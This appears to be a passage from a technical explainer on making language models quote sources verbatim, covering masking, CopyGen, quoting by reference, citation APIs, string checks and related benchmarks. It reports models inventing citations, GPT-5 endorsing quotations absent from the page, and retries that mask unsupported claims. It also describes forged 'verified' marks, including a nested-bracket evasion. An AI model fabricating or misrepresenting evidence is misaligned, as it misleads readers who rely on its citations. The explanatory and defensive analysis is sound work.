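A mask checks one token at a time, so it can allow an opening that leads only to quotations the model would find implausible as a whole. Suppose the haulier's assistant is about to quote the bridge report and has two possible openings, "The bridge is" with a probability of 0.9 and "It is" with a probability of 0.1. After "The bridge is", the model assigns 0.99 to "closed", which is not in the report, and 0.01 to "safe", the only word that follows this opening in the report. After "It is", it assigns a probability of 1 to "not", which does follow in the report. This example ignores the closing marker and any later words.

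With no mask, the model would usually write "The bridge is closed", a misquotation. With the mask, it still opens with "The bridge is" nine times out of ten, but can then only continue with "safe", even though it strongly favoured "closed".

The alternative is to sample only from complete quotations that occur in the source, choosing each in proportion to its probability under the model. "The bridge is safe" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and "It is not" has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Their sum is 0.109, so "The bridge is safe" should come up 0.009/0.109, or 8.3%, of the time.

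| Outcome | No mask | Mask at each step | Sampling among valid quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is safe" | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| "It is not" | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |
| Words not in the report | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

The distortion comes from step 3 of the algorithm. Each time the software divides by Z, it scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens until they total 1, however improbable those tokens were. After "The bridge is", Z was 0.01, so the mask multiplied the probability of that quotation by 100. In general, the mask divides the probability of a whole quotation by the product of the Z values along its path, so quotations with the smallest products gain the most.

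Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop that has soccer gloves and used soccer shoes but no new soccer shoes. A model asked to recommend soccer shoes is most likely to begin with "soccer", and the mask then allows only "gloves". Without the mask, the model gives "used soccer shoes" more than five times the probability of "soccer gloves". They also prove that the gap between masking and sampling among valid outputs can grow without limit as the model puts more of its probability on invalid outputs. This is a worst-case result, and the gap may be much smaller when a particular model quotes a particular document.

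In their correction, the software generates a quotation under the mask and multiplies the Z values along the way to get a weight between 0 and 1. It accepts the quotation with a probability equal to that weight, and otherwise starts again. In the bridge example, "The bridge is safe" has a weight of 0.01 and "It is not" has a weight of 1. The model produces the first in 90% of attempts, but the software accepts only 1% of those, so the accepted quotations occur in the right proportions, 0.009 to 0.1. If the software reaches a fixed limit of attempts without accepting a quotation, it generates a new batch of the same size and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The remaining distortion shrinks towards zero as the limit rises.

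The correction requires extra generation. In the bridge example, the software needs about nine attempts on average (1/0.109), and it needs more when the model puts almost all its probability on words that are not in the source. For a short document, a simpler solution is to have the model score every possible quotation and sample from the results. The four-sentence bridge report has 820 possible quotations if they can start and stop anywhere. If the model gives nearly all its probability to words outside the source, it may also be better to show no quotation, because the model may have been generating one for a claim that the document doesn't support.

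Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never makes a correct answer less probable, as long as the answer obeys the constraint and the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same. This sounds like the opposite of the previous conclusion, but it follows from the same division by Z. Since Z is at most 1, dividing by it never lowers the probability of an answer that the mask allows.

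The two results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with no mask, while Ye and colleagues compare it with sampling among valid outputs. In the bridge example, if "It is not" is the right quotation, the mask leaves its probability at 10%. That is no worse than without a mask, but sampling among valid outputs would produce the quotation 91.7% of the time.

The proof assumes that the right quotation satisfies the constraint and that the text before the masked part stays the same, which is not always true of quotations. The right quotation may break the constraint, for example if it needs an ellipsis or if the extracted text contains an error that the model would have corrected. In an answer with several claims, the mask may force a poor quotation early on, which then changes the text that the model continues from when it writes later claims. The proof does not cover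 those later claims.

Nguyen and colleagues experimented with reasoning tasks. In one, a model joined the last letters of several names. It reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer from the reasoning, with or without a mask that removed invalid answers. Masking raised the average accuracy of all six models shown by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, though for some the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the harm reported in earlier studies to differences in prompts and output formats. They did not test quotations, whose valid outputs are much less regular than strings of letters.

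### CopyGen and the problem of where to stop

Masking keeps a model inside the source, but some tasks ask for one particular passage from beginning to end. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues present CopyGen, an addition to an existing model that is meant to solve this problem. The model itself stays unchanged. Three small networks trained on examples make the decisions about copying:

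- Triggering. At each step, software finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If it is shorter than five tokens, the model writes the next token normally. Otherwise one of the small networks decides whether to start copying.
- Length proposal. A second network predicts how many further tokens to copy. On the scientific articles, with Qwen3-8B, half of its proposals were longer than 197 tokens.
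- Verification. The model scores the proposed tokens, and software computes the source margin of each, its lead over the best alternative. A third network adds a correction to the margin. The output then receives all the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is zero or less.

If the matching run occurs in several places, the software tries the continuations and keeps the one with the longest accepted stretch.

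The correction should raise the next source token's score when the model is about to miscopy it mid-passage, and lower it when the passage should end. A fixed correction cannot do both, since the two cases have similar margins. Adding 1 to every margin improved Qwen3-8B's average on the three realistic tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the trained network, which also uses the model's internal state, reached 72.9%.

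CopyGen does not guarantee verbatim text, because the model can return to normal writing at any token. Its output needs the same check as any other quotation.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on four tasks: extracting clauses from contracts, finding passages in scientific articles, reproducing blocks of code and copying long random keys. They compared it with ordinary decoding and with a rule-based mask that allows only continuations found in the source. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B).

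| Decoding | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Rule-based mask | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |

On average, the rule-based mask was no better than no mask. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a rule cannot reliably detect where the requested passage starts and stops. The mask helped with code, where it beat CopyGen, but failed completely on contracts, where the clauses had to appear inside a JSON structure. JSON writes line breaks and quotation marks as special codes, so even a correctly copied clause may not match the source exactly. A system like GopherCite, which switches its mask off outside quotations, would avoid part of this problem but would still have to handle the codes.

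These percentages are the share of answers that reproduced the requested span exactly and in the required format, after blank lines and surrounding spaces were removed. They don't measure how often a model misquotes, because an answer also scores zero if it copies the wrong clause perfectly or copies the right clause but omits a bracket in the JSON. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random keys exactly but scored 56% on contracts, so many of its errors on contracts probably came from choosing the wrong clauses or formatting the output incorrectly.

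Results from further training support the same conclusion. After Zhang and colleagues trained the three small models on 658 contract examples, the models' scores on contracts with ordinary decoding rose from 13.7% to an average of 95.0%, and CopyGen added only 0.2 points. Random keys test copying more directly because the models don't have to choose a passage. CopyGen raised the trained models' scores from 81.3% to 95.7% on these keys.

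CopyGen also made generation about 15 times faster on average, since it can add a long stretch of text in one step. In two widely used systems for running models, the speedup was a little under six times. But its three networks need training examples of the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained the networks only on articles and code, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3% on contracts, the same as with ordinary decoding. After training on contracts, it scored 34.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not test scanned documents with recognition errors, or languages other than English.

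## Quoting by reference, with software copying the text

Quoting by reference keeps the quotation out of the model's output, unlike constrained decoding and CopyGen. Software splits the source document into numbered units, the model writes only the number of a unit, and a program looks up that number and displays the stored text. The model cannot alter the quoted words because it never writes them, but it can still pick the wrong unit.

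### From a number to a quotation

Split into sentences, the bridge report looks like this in storage:

| Number | Stored text | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge is safe for cars. | 0–28 |
| 2 | It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is replaced. | 29–107 |
| 3 | The 2019 report said the bridge is safe for all traffic. | 108–164 |
| 4 | That finding is withdrawn. | 165–191 |

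The last column counts from 0 and excludes the end position. When the haulier asks about a 20-tonne lorry, the software goes through these steps:

1. It puts each number in front of its sentence and sends the numbered report to the model with the question.
2. It instructs the model to answer in its own words and to put the number of the supporting sentence, in square brackets, after each claim.
3. The model writes "No, not until the east bearing is replaced [2]".
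4. A parser, which is a program that picks out the formatted parts of a text, finds the [2] and looks it up in the table.
5. The program displays sentence 2 next to the claim, with a link to characters 29–107 of the report.

If the model writes [7], the lookup fails because the report has only four sentences. The program can then show an error or have the model try again. It could also drop the citation silently, but then the claim would stay on the screen with nothing to warn the haulier.

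If the model writes [1] instead of [2], the lookup still succeeds, and the haulier reads "The bridge is safe for cars" next to a claim about a bearing. The haulier will probably notice the mismatch. But if the model answers "Yes" and cites [3], the haulier sees a real sentence that appears to settle the question, and no lookup can detect the problem.

A model that writes out a quotation itself may get a word or two wrong, but if it gives the wrong sentence number, the software copies a different sentence from the source. The wrong sentence is easy to spot in a short report, but much harder to spot in a contract whose clauses differ only in a date or a figure.

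### Deterministic quoting

Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a version of this method in 2024 and called it deterministic quoting. He started from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection and passes them to the model with the question. His software splits the documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each one a unique reference string, such as a title with a section number.

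The model is prompted to write a plain summary and to quote whole sections, each under its reference string. After the last call to the model, the program keeps each reference string but replaces the quoted wording with the stored paragraph that the string identifies. If the string matches no stored text, the quotation is invalid. Readers see the inserted text on a blue background and the model's own sentences on white.

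In this basic version, the developer pays for the model to write quotations that the program throws away. Comparing each discarded quotation with the stored paragraph could help catch errors, because if the two barely resemble each other, the model probably gave the wrong reference. Yeung suggests matching on text similarity as one possible improvement.

Yeung compared the method with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 questions from a private dataset. All the text in the blue boxes was verbatim, as the design ensures. Invented content outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, the share of quotations that were relevant rose from 90% to 92%, and the share of questions answered rose from 83% to 88%. The last two gains are only about one and three questions, respectively, so the test suggests only that the method does not make answers noticeably worse. Yeung calls the results preliminary.

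Making references unique takes some work, because several documents may contain a "Section 1: Introduction" and a collection may hold several revisions of the same document. If the haulier's assistant had both the 2019 report and the new one, and both used the string "Inspection report, findings", the lookup could return the withdrawn finding. The string therefore needs to include the date or version. The model may still pick misleading quotations, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Deterministic Quoting*.

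### Symbolic references inside a sentence

The same idea works for single values in the middle of a sentence. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models data in named fields, such as basketball statistics, and had them write the field's name in double curly brackets wherever a value belonged. A parser then filled in the values. If the bridge report had a field called weight_limit, the model would write "not safe for lorries above {{weight_limit}}", and the parser would replace the field name and brackets with "12 tonnes".

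A reference to a missing field came out as "undefined". In tests on biographies and basketball summaries, between 0% and 4% of outputs contained at least one such error. In rare cases the whole template failed, and the program displayed a notice that the text was unavailable.

A reference can be wrong even when the displayed text is right, because two fields can hold the same value. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries from each of two models, and judged 99.77% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. They also tried a simple program that searched each finished summary for values in the data and linked every match to its field. Only 35.4% and 46.1% of its references were correct, respectively, presumably because the same number appears in many places in a statistics table. Recording the source while the model is writing can therefore be much easier than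 reconstructing it later.

Writing with references can also make answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 when it wrote references directly. GPT-4 dropped only from 30 to 28. Having GPT-4 write an ordinary answer first and then convert it to use references helped a little on these questions, but takes about twice as many output tokens.

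Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether people notice a wrong reference. In some summaries, they replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2, and asked 60 people to judge whether each summary matched the data. When people could hover over a number to see where it came from, they decided 20% faster on average, but they were no better at finding the errors.

### What model providers promise

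Several companies now offer citations through their APIs, the interfaces that developers' programs use to access a model. Anthropic's version, for its Claude models, is the closest to the method above. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model writes its citations in an internal format, which software turns into the cited text and its location, given as a range of characters for plain text or a range of pages for a PDF. Developers can also supply their own blocks, which the software leaves as they are.

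In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* still said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version no longer includes that sentence and describes citations as the exact passages that support each claim. In its advice on extracting data, Anthropic warns that the API does not guarantee a value or a citation for every field. This is compatible with the old guarantee, which covered where a citation points but not whether there is one. Anthropic also states in its code examples that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. A valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that does not support the claim, and Anthropic gives no error rate for that.

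The feature works poorly with strict output formats. In May, Anthropic rejected any request that combined citations with its tool for enforcing a JSON format, because citations have to appear between pieces of text. The current advice is to ask for one line per field and build the JSON afterwards, since asking for only JSON may produce few citations or none.

Other providers' features mostly link part of the answer to a source, without marking the supporting words in that source. The table is based on Cohere's *RAG Citations*, Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, Mistral's *Citations & References*, and OpenAI's *File search* and web search guides.

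| Feature | Location returned | Source text returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, documents | characters, pages or blocks in the source | the cited passage |
| Cohere, documents | characters in the answer | the whole cited document, as the developer supplied it |
| Google Cloud, grounding | bytes in the answer | content for a developer's own collection; only address, title and domain for web pages |
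| Mistral, references | none in the source; only reference numbers | none; the developer's code looks it up |
| OpenAI, web search | characters in the answer | none; only address and title |
| OpenAI, file search | one position in the answer | none by default; search results on request |

To get exact quotations from most of these features, a developer has to build the last step. With Cohere's, they can submit each sentence as a separate document, so that the cited document is the quotation. Mistral's sample program looks up each reference number in the stored search results and prints a title and web address. It could also print the passages stored there. Mistral does not promise that every reference number will match a stored result, and the sample program would stop with an error if one didn't.

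OpenAI's example of a file search answer cites the same file twice at position 992 and twice at position 1176, with identical entries at each position. A reader learns which file to open, but not which paragraph to read. Google Cloud has a field for confidence scores on whether a source supports a claim, but it is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

OpenAI recommends that developers who build their own citations have the model write only a source's ID and use ordinary code to find the exact location, because mixing the two tends to cause formatting errors. The suggested prompt tells the model never to invent an ID. The model may still invent one, and OpenAI also advises developers to validate citations before displaying them.

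### How large a unit should be

The choice of unit decides what a quotation can leave out. For the claim that a 20-tonne lorry may not cross, the haulier might see any of these:

| Unit | Possible quotation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" | the boundary can fall after "not" |
| Line | "safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the" | so can a line break |
| Sentence | all of sentence 2 | "It" has no explanation |
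| Paragraph | the whole report | the reader has to find the relevant part |
| Document | only the title "Inspection report" | the reader has to open and search it |

Quoting whole sentences keeps any "not" they contain, as it does under a mask, but the model can still cite sentence 3, which reports a finding, without sentence 4, which withdraws it. Letting the model cite a range such as [3–4] helps, but the model still has to choose the range. One sentence in a contract may also fill half a page, and quoting all of it is not much more helpful to the reader than quoting a paragraph.

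Smaller units also give the model more numbers to mix up. OpenAI recommends blocks, such as a paragraph of a contract, as the default for most systems, and describes line ranges as more exact but harder for the model.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) used even smaller pieces. They had GPT-4 summarise medical notes, split each summary into claims, and match each claim to a passage in the note. Clinicians checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from false statements in the summaries, and some covered only one of two relevant sentences. The study tested the whole process and let GPT-4 choose any passage, so it does not show how much of the error came from the small size of the pieces.

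Character positions would be the most precise references, but a model reads text as tokens, so it would have to count characters it cannot see directly. It is safer for the model to name a sentence and for software to work out its character positions, as in the bridge table. A developer can also store individual sentences for the model to cite, then show readers the surrounding paragraph with the cited sentence marked.

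### What the guarantee depends on

The program copies the stored text as it is, including scanning errors and stray symbols like the backslashes in the trait database. Anthropic's feature cites PDFs only through their extracted text, so it cannot cite a scan with no extractable text. If a PDF does have text, that text may still contain recognition errors from an earlier scan.

Edits to the document can also make a reference point to the wrong text. If someone changes the first sentence to "The bridge is currently safe for cars", everything after that point moves by ten characters. A program that looks up characters 29–107 in the new version will display "for cars. It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes until the east bearing is". A developer can avoid this by storing the text of each unit together with the version it came from. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can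 show whether the file has changed since. Keeping the original file lets an evaluator compare the stored text with the page.

How the program splits the source text also needs testing. A program that cuts at every full stop followed by a space would split "above approx. 12 tonnes" in the middle. Lists can cause worse errors. If the item "cross the bridge" appears under the heading "Lorries must not:", a program that stores the item alone creates a quotation with the opposite meaning. Anthropic recommends supplying custom blocks for lists and transcripts, which lets the developer keep the heading and the item together.

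Finally, the quoted text has to reach the screen without passing through a model again, which is why Yeung puts the lookup after all calls to the model. A quotation is no longer guaranteed to be verbatim if a second model shortens or translates the answer, or if the model repeats the quotation from an earlier turn without a new reference. As in GopherCite's design, the guarantee doesn't cover the model's own sentences, so the display has to mark copied text in a way that the model cannot produce itself.

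### Cost and errors compared with constrained decoding

If every word and full stop is one token, as assumed earlier, a model that quotes sentence 2 under a mask has to generate 16 tokens. A bracketed number takes perhaps three, even when it refers to a 200-token clause. Numbering the sentences makes the input longer, however. An article of 4,000 tokens with 20 tokens per sentence has 200 sentences, so labels of three tokens each add 600 tokens, or 15%. Anthropic describes the extra input for its feature as slight and does not charge output tokens for the cited text.

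Quoting by reference also works with any model that can follow the format, even through another company's API, where a developer may not be able to apply a mask. But a reference always copies a whole unit, while a mask lets the model quote only the words it needs. A mask that can start and stop anywhere allows 820 different quotations from the bridge report, while references to whole sentences or unbroken ranges of them allow only ten.

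Masking and quoting by reference also tend to produce different errors. A mask can force the model to finish a poor quotation because its opening looked promising. References largely avoid this because the model chooses a whole sentence at once, but it has to keep track of which number belongs to which sentence, and one wrong digit is enough to miss the right sentence.

Developers can combine the two methods by masking only the reference, so that the model can write [1] to [4] but never [7]. The open-source tool citeformer does this for models run on a developer's own computer. For several commercial APIs, it relies on the provider to enforce a format that accepts only existing IDs. In a test described in citeformer's *Guarantees*, the prompt required citations to sources 7 and 8 when there were only six. The model cited these nonexistent sources every time without the tool and never with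 it.

This makes every reference valid, but it can also hide a mistake. Without the mask, any lookup would catch a model trying to cite a seventh sentence in a four-sentence report. If the mask turns the 7 into a 3, the haulier gets a real sentence about a withdrawn finding, and the program has no sign of the mistake.

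## Checking quotations after they are written

In a string check, the model writes its quotations as ordinary text, and a program then searches the source document for the quoted words. The check can catch most misquotations before a reader relies on them, whereas a mask or a lookup table prevents them while the model writes.

### The procedure

Suppose a model tells the haulier that a 20-tonne lorry may not cross yet, and supports this with "it is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes". A typical check has five steps:

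1. Find the quotations. A parser picks out the text between the markers that the prompt told the model to use. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, a marker was a pair of double curly brackets containing the name of a guideline section, a vertical bar and the quotation.
2. Normalise the quotation and the source by the same rules, and keep a record of where each character stood in the original.
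3. Search the document that the model named. If the program searched all documents at once, words from the 2019 report could pass as words from the new one.
4. Record the position. Here the match covers characters 29–71, so the program can link to them. If it finds several matches, it records them all.
5. Report the result, together with the rule that the quotation passed.

The last step matters because the label "verified" alone can cover very different matches. *GRACE*, the study of questions about Canadian law, sorts quotations into six tiers. The first is for exact copies. The second allows differences in spacing and emphasis, and the third allows differences in quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation. The fourth is for quotations joined from separate fragments that all appear in the statute, the fifth is for those with at least half of their fragments in it, and the sixth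 is for everything else. The fourth tier exists because Nemotron, the model that wrote the quotations, often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. Lawyers accept such quotations, but a plain text search would have counted them as fabricated.

The fourth tier would also accept "The bridge is safe for … lorries above 12 tonnes" as a quotation from the bridge report, because both pieces occur in it. A reader who sees the label "assembled" at least knows to check what the ellipsis leaves out.

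Some checks report a score or test only fragments of a quotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's ideas are, aligns the tokens of each quotation with those of the source and computes a confidence score. A quotation that drops a "not" can still score high, so a program should also show the words that differ. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in modern fiction, searches the whole King James Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation. If one matching fragment were enough, "The bridge is safe for lorries" would pass whenever the source contained "bridge is safe for", whatever word came next.

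### Why a program should do the comparing

A developer could instead ask a second model whether the quotation is genuine, but this is risky. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and briefs, changed only the page number, and gave fourteen model configurations the text of the wrong page. GPT-5 rejected 55.5% of the altered citations from court opinions.

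Many of the citations that GPT-5 wrongly accepted came with a quotation, and in 92% of these the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page. In one example, the passage quoted a court on the need to analyse statements in context, but the page was about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar. A character search would have flagged the quotation as missing. It would also have rejected some genuine quotations, such as those that contain square brackets or run over a page break, and the 92% figure does not show how many.

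Verma then gave the models instructions that included checking whether the quoted words were on the page. GPT-5's detection rate on the court opinions rose to 68.8%, but its false alarm rate on correct citations rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. False alarms rose for every model on both sets of documents. Newer models may do better, but a text search takes very little computing and gives the same result every time, so there is little reason to leave this step to a model.

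### What a check can reach

Unlike a mask or quoting by reference, a string check needs only two texts, so it works on the output of any model.

Checking quotations after they are written also works on text that people wrote. An AI checking system that Liu and colleagues built found more than ten citation errors in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. The check can also be done when the source becomes available later. If a model answers the haulier's question from memory and the council publishes the report a week afterwards, a program can still compare the answer with the report.

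The check can run last, so it also catches quotations that a second model has altered. If a quotation isn't in the named document, the program can search the others. Telling the haulier that the words are in the 2019 report, not the new one, is more useful than reporting "not found".

### When a quotation fails

The simplest response is to leave the quotation in place and mark it as unverified. This removes nothing from the answer, but readers have to do the checking that the quotation was meant to spare them. If the program often rejects genuine quotations because of formatting differences, readers will probably learn to ignore the mark.

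Deleting a quotation that fails the check keeps the reader from seeing a false quotation but leaves the claim without support. In the clinical study, Claude Haiku 4.5 attached a quotation to 74.8% of its claims, but only 56.5% of its claims had one that passed the check. For GPT-5.4, the share fell only from 99.8% to 98.3%. The program should therefore tell the reader when it has deleted a quotation, or delete the claim too. *GRACE* drops a whole question if any of its quotations falls in the two lowest tiers. That suits a dataset, which can lose a few questions, but not the haulier, who needs an answer to a single question. Even in a dataset, it may leave too few questions about provisions that are hard to quote.

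The program can also ask the model to retry a failed quotation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a quotation takes 1/p attempts on average. GopherCite produced verbatim quotations about 75% of the time without a mask, so each would take about 1.33 attempts. At that rate, all five quotations in an answer would be verbatim on the first try 0.75⁵ = 23.7% of the time. The table compares these results with those for two pass rates from the clinical study.

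| Pass rate per quotation | Attempts per quotation | All five pass first time | Whole answers written until all five pass together | Answers with a failure left after three attempts per quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.45 | 15.6% | 6.4 | 14.0% |
| 75% (GopherCite, no mask) | 1.33 | 23.7% | 4.2 | 7.6% |
| 97.4% (GPT-5.4) | 1.03 | 87.7% | 1.1 | under 0.01% |

If an answer has five quotations and each has a 75% chance of passing the check, the model writes about 6.7 quotations on average when it repeats only the failed ones, and about 21 when it rewrites the whole answer each time. It is therefore better to repeat only the failed quotations.

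In practice the attempts are not independent. A model that misquotes a passage once, perhaps because the passage repeats a stock phrase, is likely to misquote it again, and a model that always picks the most probable token will give the same wrong quotation to the same prompt. A retry works better if the program changes the prompt, for example by adding the failed quotation and the closest passage in the source.

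Retrying can also hide evidence that a claim is unsupported. A model may invent a quotation because the document contains no support for its claim. When told to try again, it may quote a short phrase that is in the document but has little to do with the claim. The check then passes, and the reader doesn't learn of the earlier failures unless the program reports them.

If the failed quotation closely resembles one passage, the program can replace it with the source's own words without using the model. For example, if the model wrote "now safe" where the source has "not safe", the reader would see "not safe" beside the model's claim and could notice the contradiction.

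### GopherCite's training penalty

A failed check can also change how the model behaves in future. Menick and colleagues built one into the reinforcement learning stage of GopherCite's training, in which the reward model's scores steered the model. A program inspected each answer and subtracted a penalty if it found any of six faults:

| Fault | Example with the bridge report |
|---|---|
| Malformed quotation | the closing marker is missing, or the quotation itself contains a marker |
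| Wrong title | "Bridge survey", when the prompt contains only "Inspection report" |
| Wrong quotation | "until the east bearing is repaired" |
| Empty claim | a quotation with no answer before it |
| Empty quotation | nothing between the square brackets |
| Short quotation (length below 5) | "safe" |

The comparison with the source ignored capitalization. Menick and colleagues tried penalties of 2 and 3 and chose 2. Their mask was only a prototype.

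The penalty mattered because neither the reward model nor the raters could have noticed a well-written fabrication. The reward model saw the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the document, so that it judged answers on the same information as the raters. The raters were told that the evidence was always a legitimate quotation.

Penalizing the last two faults keeps a model from avoiding the penalty by quoting nothing or a single common word. The reward model, rather than the penalty, trains the model to choose which passage to quote. After reinforcement learning, raters found 46.3% of GopherCite's first answers to the Reddit questions both plausible and supported, up from 36.4%, but that gain reflects the reward model and the penalty together.

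Training makes misquotations rarer but does not eliminate them, so the program still has to check each quotation when the model is in use. A model also learns only from faults that the program can detect. In GopherCite's format, an invented quotation in ordinary quotation marks inside the claim would have brought no penalty.

### Marks that the model cannot forge

A reader who sees a tick or the word "verified" next to a quotation will assume that the quotation was checked. But a language model can write these marks without checking anything. It may well do so if earlier answers in the same conversation contain ticks, because it tends to continue patterns in its prompt. Some pipelines instruct the model to write such marks. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* instructs GPT-5.4 to mark uncertain citations "unverified". This flag only records the model's doubt, and a citation without it may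 still be wrong, so the pipeline also looks up the model's citations in a database of papers.

The mark is reliable only if software adds it after the check, having first removed any imitations from the model's text. A single round of deletion can leave an imitation behind. For example, if the mark is "[verified]" and the model writes "[veri[verified]fied]", deleting the inner mark leaves a valid-looking one. The software has to repeat the deletion until nothing changes, or replace the brackets with characters that have no special meaning. It also has to check for look-alike characters.

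Source documents can also contain fake marks. If a web page includes the words "[verified] The bridge is safe", a model can quote them exactly and pass the check, and the reader then sees a mark that the page's author wrote. Deleting the mark would alter a genuine quotation, so the program should display the brackets as plain text. The safest design stores the result of the check in a data field separate from the text, and the screen shows it as a colour or an icon. The debate experiments in the next section depend on marks of this kind because the judge has to trust them.

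The parser in step 1 finds only quotations in the required format. If the model writes that the inspector called the bridge "fully repaired", in ordinary quotation marks, the program doesn't check those words, though readers may trust them just as much as a checked quotation. An answer without any marked quotations has no failures, so a pass rate means little without the share of claims that carry a quotation. In the clinical study, GPT-4.1-mini attached a quotation to only 49.6% of its claims, and GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave none.

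A program can also search the documents for everything in ordinary quotation marks. Some of that text will be titles, words used ironically or phrases from the user's question, which may not appear in the documents. A cautious design therefore labels unmatched text "not checked" instead of "false".

### Checking against a whole corpus

When a model writes from memory without naming a document, a program can check whether its words occur anywhere in a trusted collection. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) used such a check in *Verifiable by Design* to train models to quote more from Wikipedia, a method they call Quote-Tuning.

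Their test relies on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, software uses each of several hash functions to compute a position in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a string, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. If any bit is 0, the string is not in the collection. If all are 1, it almost certainly is, though other strings may have set the same bits by chance. With ten bits per string and seven hash functions, about 0.8% of absent strings are wrongly reported as present. The filter is fast and small, but it stores neither the text nor its location, so it can't be used to find where a quotation comes from.

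Zhang, Marone and colleagues combine the lookups into a figure called the QUIP score:

QUIP(x) = (25-character runs of x that occur in the collection) / (all 25-character runs of x)

"It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes" has 42 characters, so it contains 18 overlapping runs of 25 characters. If the collection is the bridge report, all 18 appear in it. If the model writes "now" instead of "not", nine of the runs contain the wrong letter and the score drops to 50%, while the similarity based on edit distance is still 97.6%.

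For training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program ranks them by QUIP score, so no human ratings are needed. The program picks two answers of similar length, one of which quotes clearly more than the other. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, then makes the model more likely to write answers like the one that quotes more and less likely to write answers like the other.

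With Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, the average score for continuing Wikipedia passages rose from 25.7 to 59.2. On questions that people had typed into Google, it rose from 34.9 to 54.5, and the answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as before. Results on general ability tests fell by less than two points. Asking the model to use information attributable to Wikipedia raised the score on the Google questions only to 36.2, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers raised it to 50.4.

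The score does not measure whether the copied words are relevant or true in their new context. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, the untrained model named LeBron James. The trained one correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and wrote that he "has won the award a record six times", wording that also appears in Wikipedia. Those words would have counted toward its score even after James's name. Likewise, "The bridge is safe for all traffic" scores 100% against the bridge report. Zhang, Marone and colleagues leave completeness and usefulness to future work, and note that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, probably because Wikipedia is fairly reliable. A collection with more errors might have had the opposite effect.

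### When the source has to be found first

A legal brief names its sources without including their text, so anyone checking a quotation has to find the case before searching it. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues published LePhantomCite, a benchmark that tests how well AI systems do both steps.

The dataset contains 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from 245 real appeal briefs, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. They invented citations, paired a case name with another case's reference, changed page numbers, replaced one or two words of a quotation with synonyms, or altered what a case decided. In one planted misquotation, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". Language models wrote the other 300, which are statements about what a case decided, and the researchers checked them by hand. The test set has 390 excerpts.

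Most systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, in up to 30 steps per excerpt. Recall is the share of errors a system found, precision is the share of its warnings that were right, and F1 combines the two.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
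| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-5 with search found the most errors, but about three in five of its warnings were false. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave far fewer false warnings but missed more than a third of the errors. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset are faulty. That is probably more than in most real filings, so in practice a larger share of the warnings would be false.

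In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the planted misquotations, while in Verma's tests it accepted quotations that were nowhere on the page. The different set-ups may explain this. Verma's models had only the page in their prompt. In LePhantomCite, GPT-5 could search inside the opinions it had retrieved, so software could do at least part of the comparing, and 38.9% of the model's actions were searching or reading those opinions.

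Wrong page numbers were much harder to detect, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. Of the opinions the systems retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, since many cases have page numbers only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

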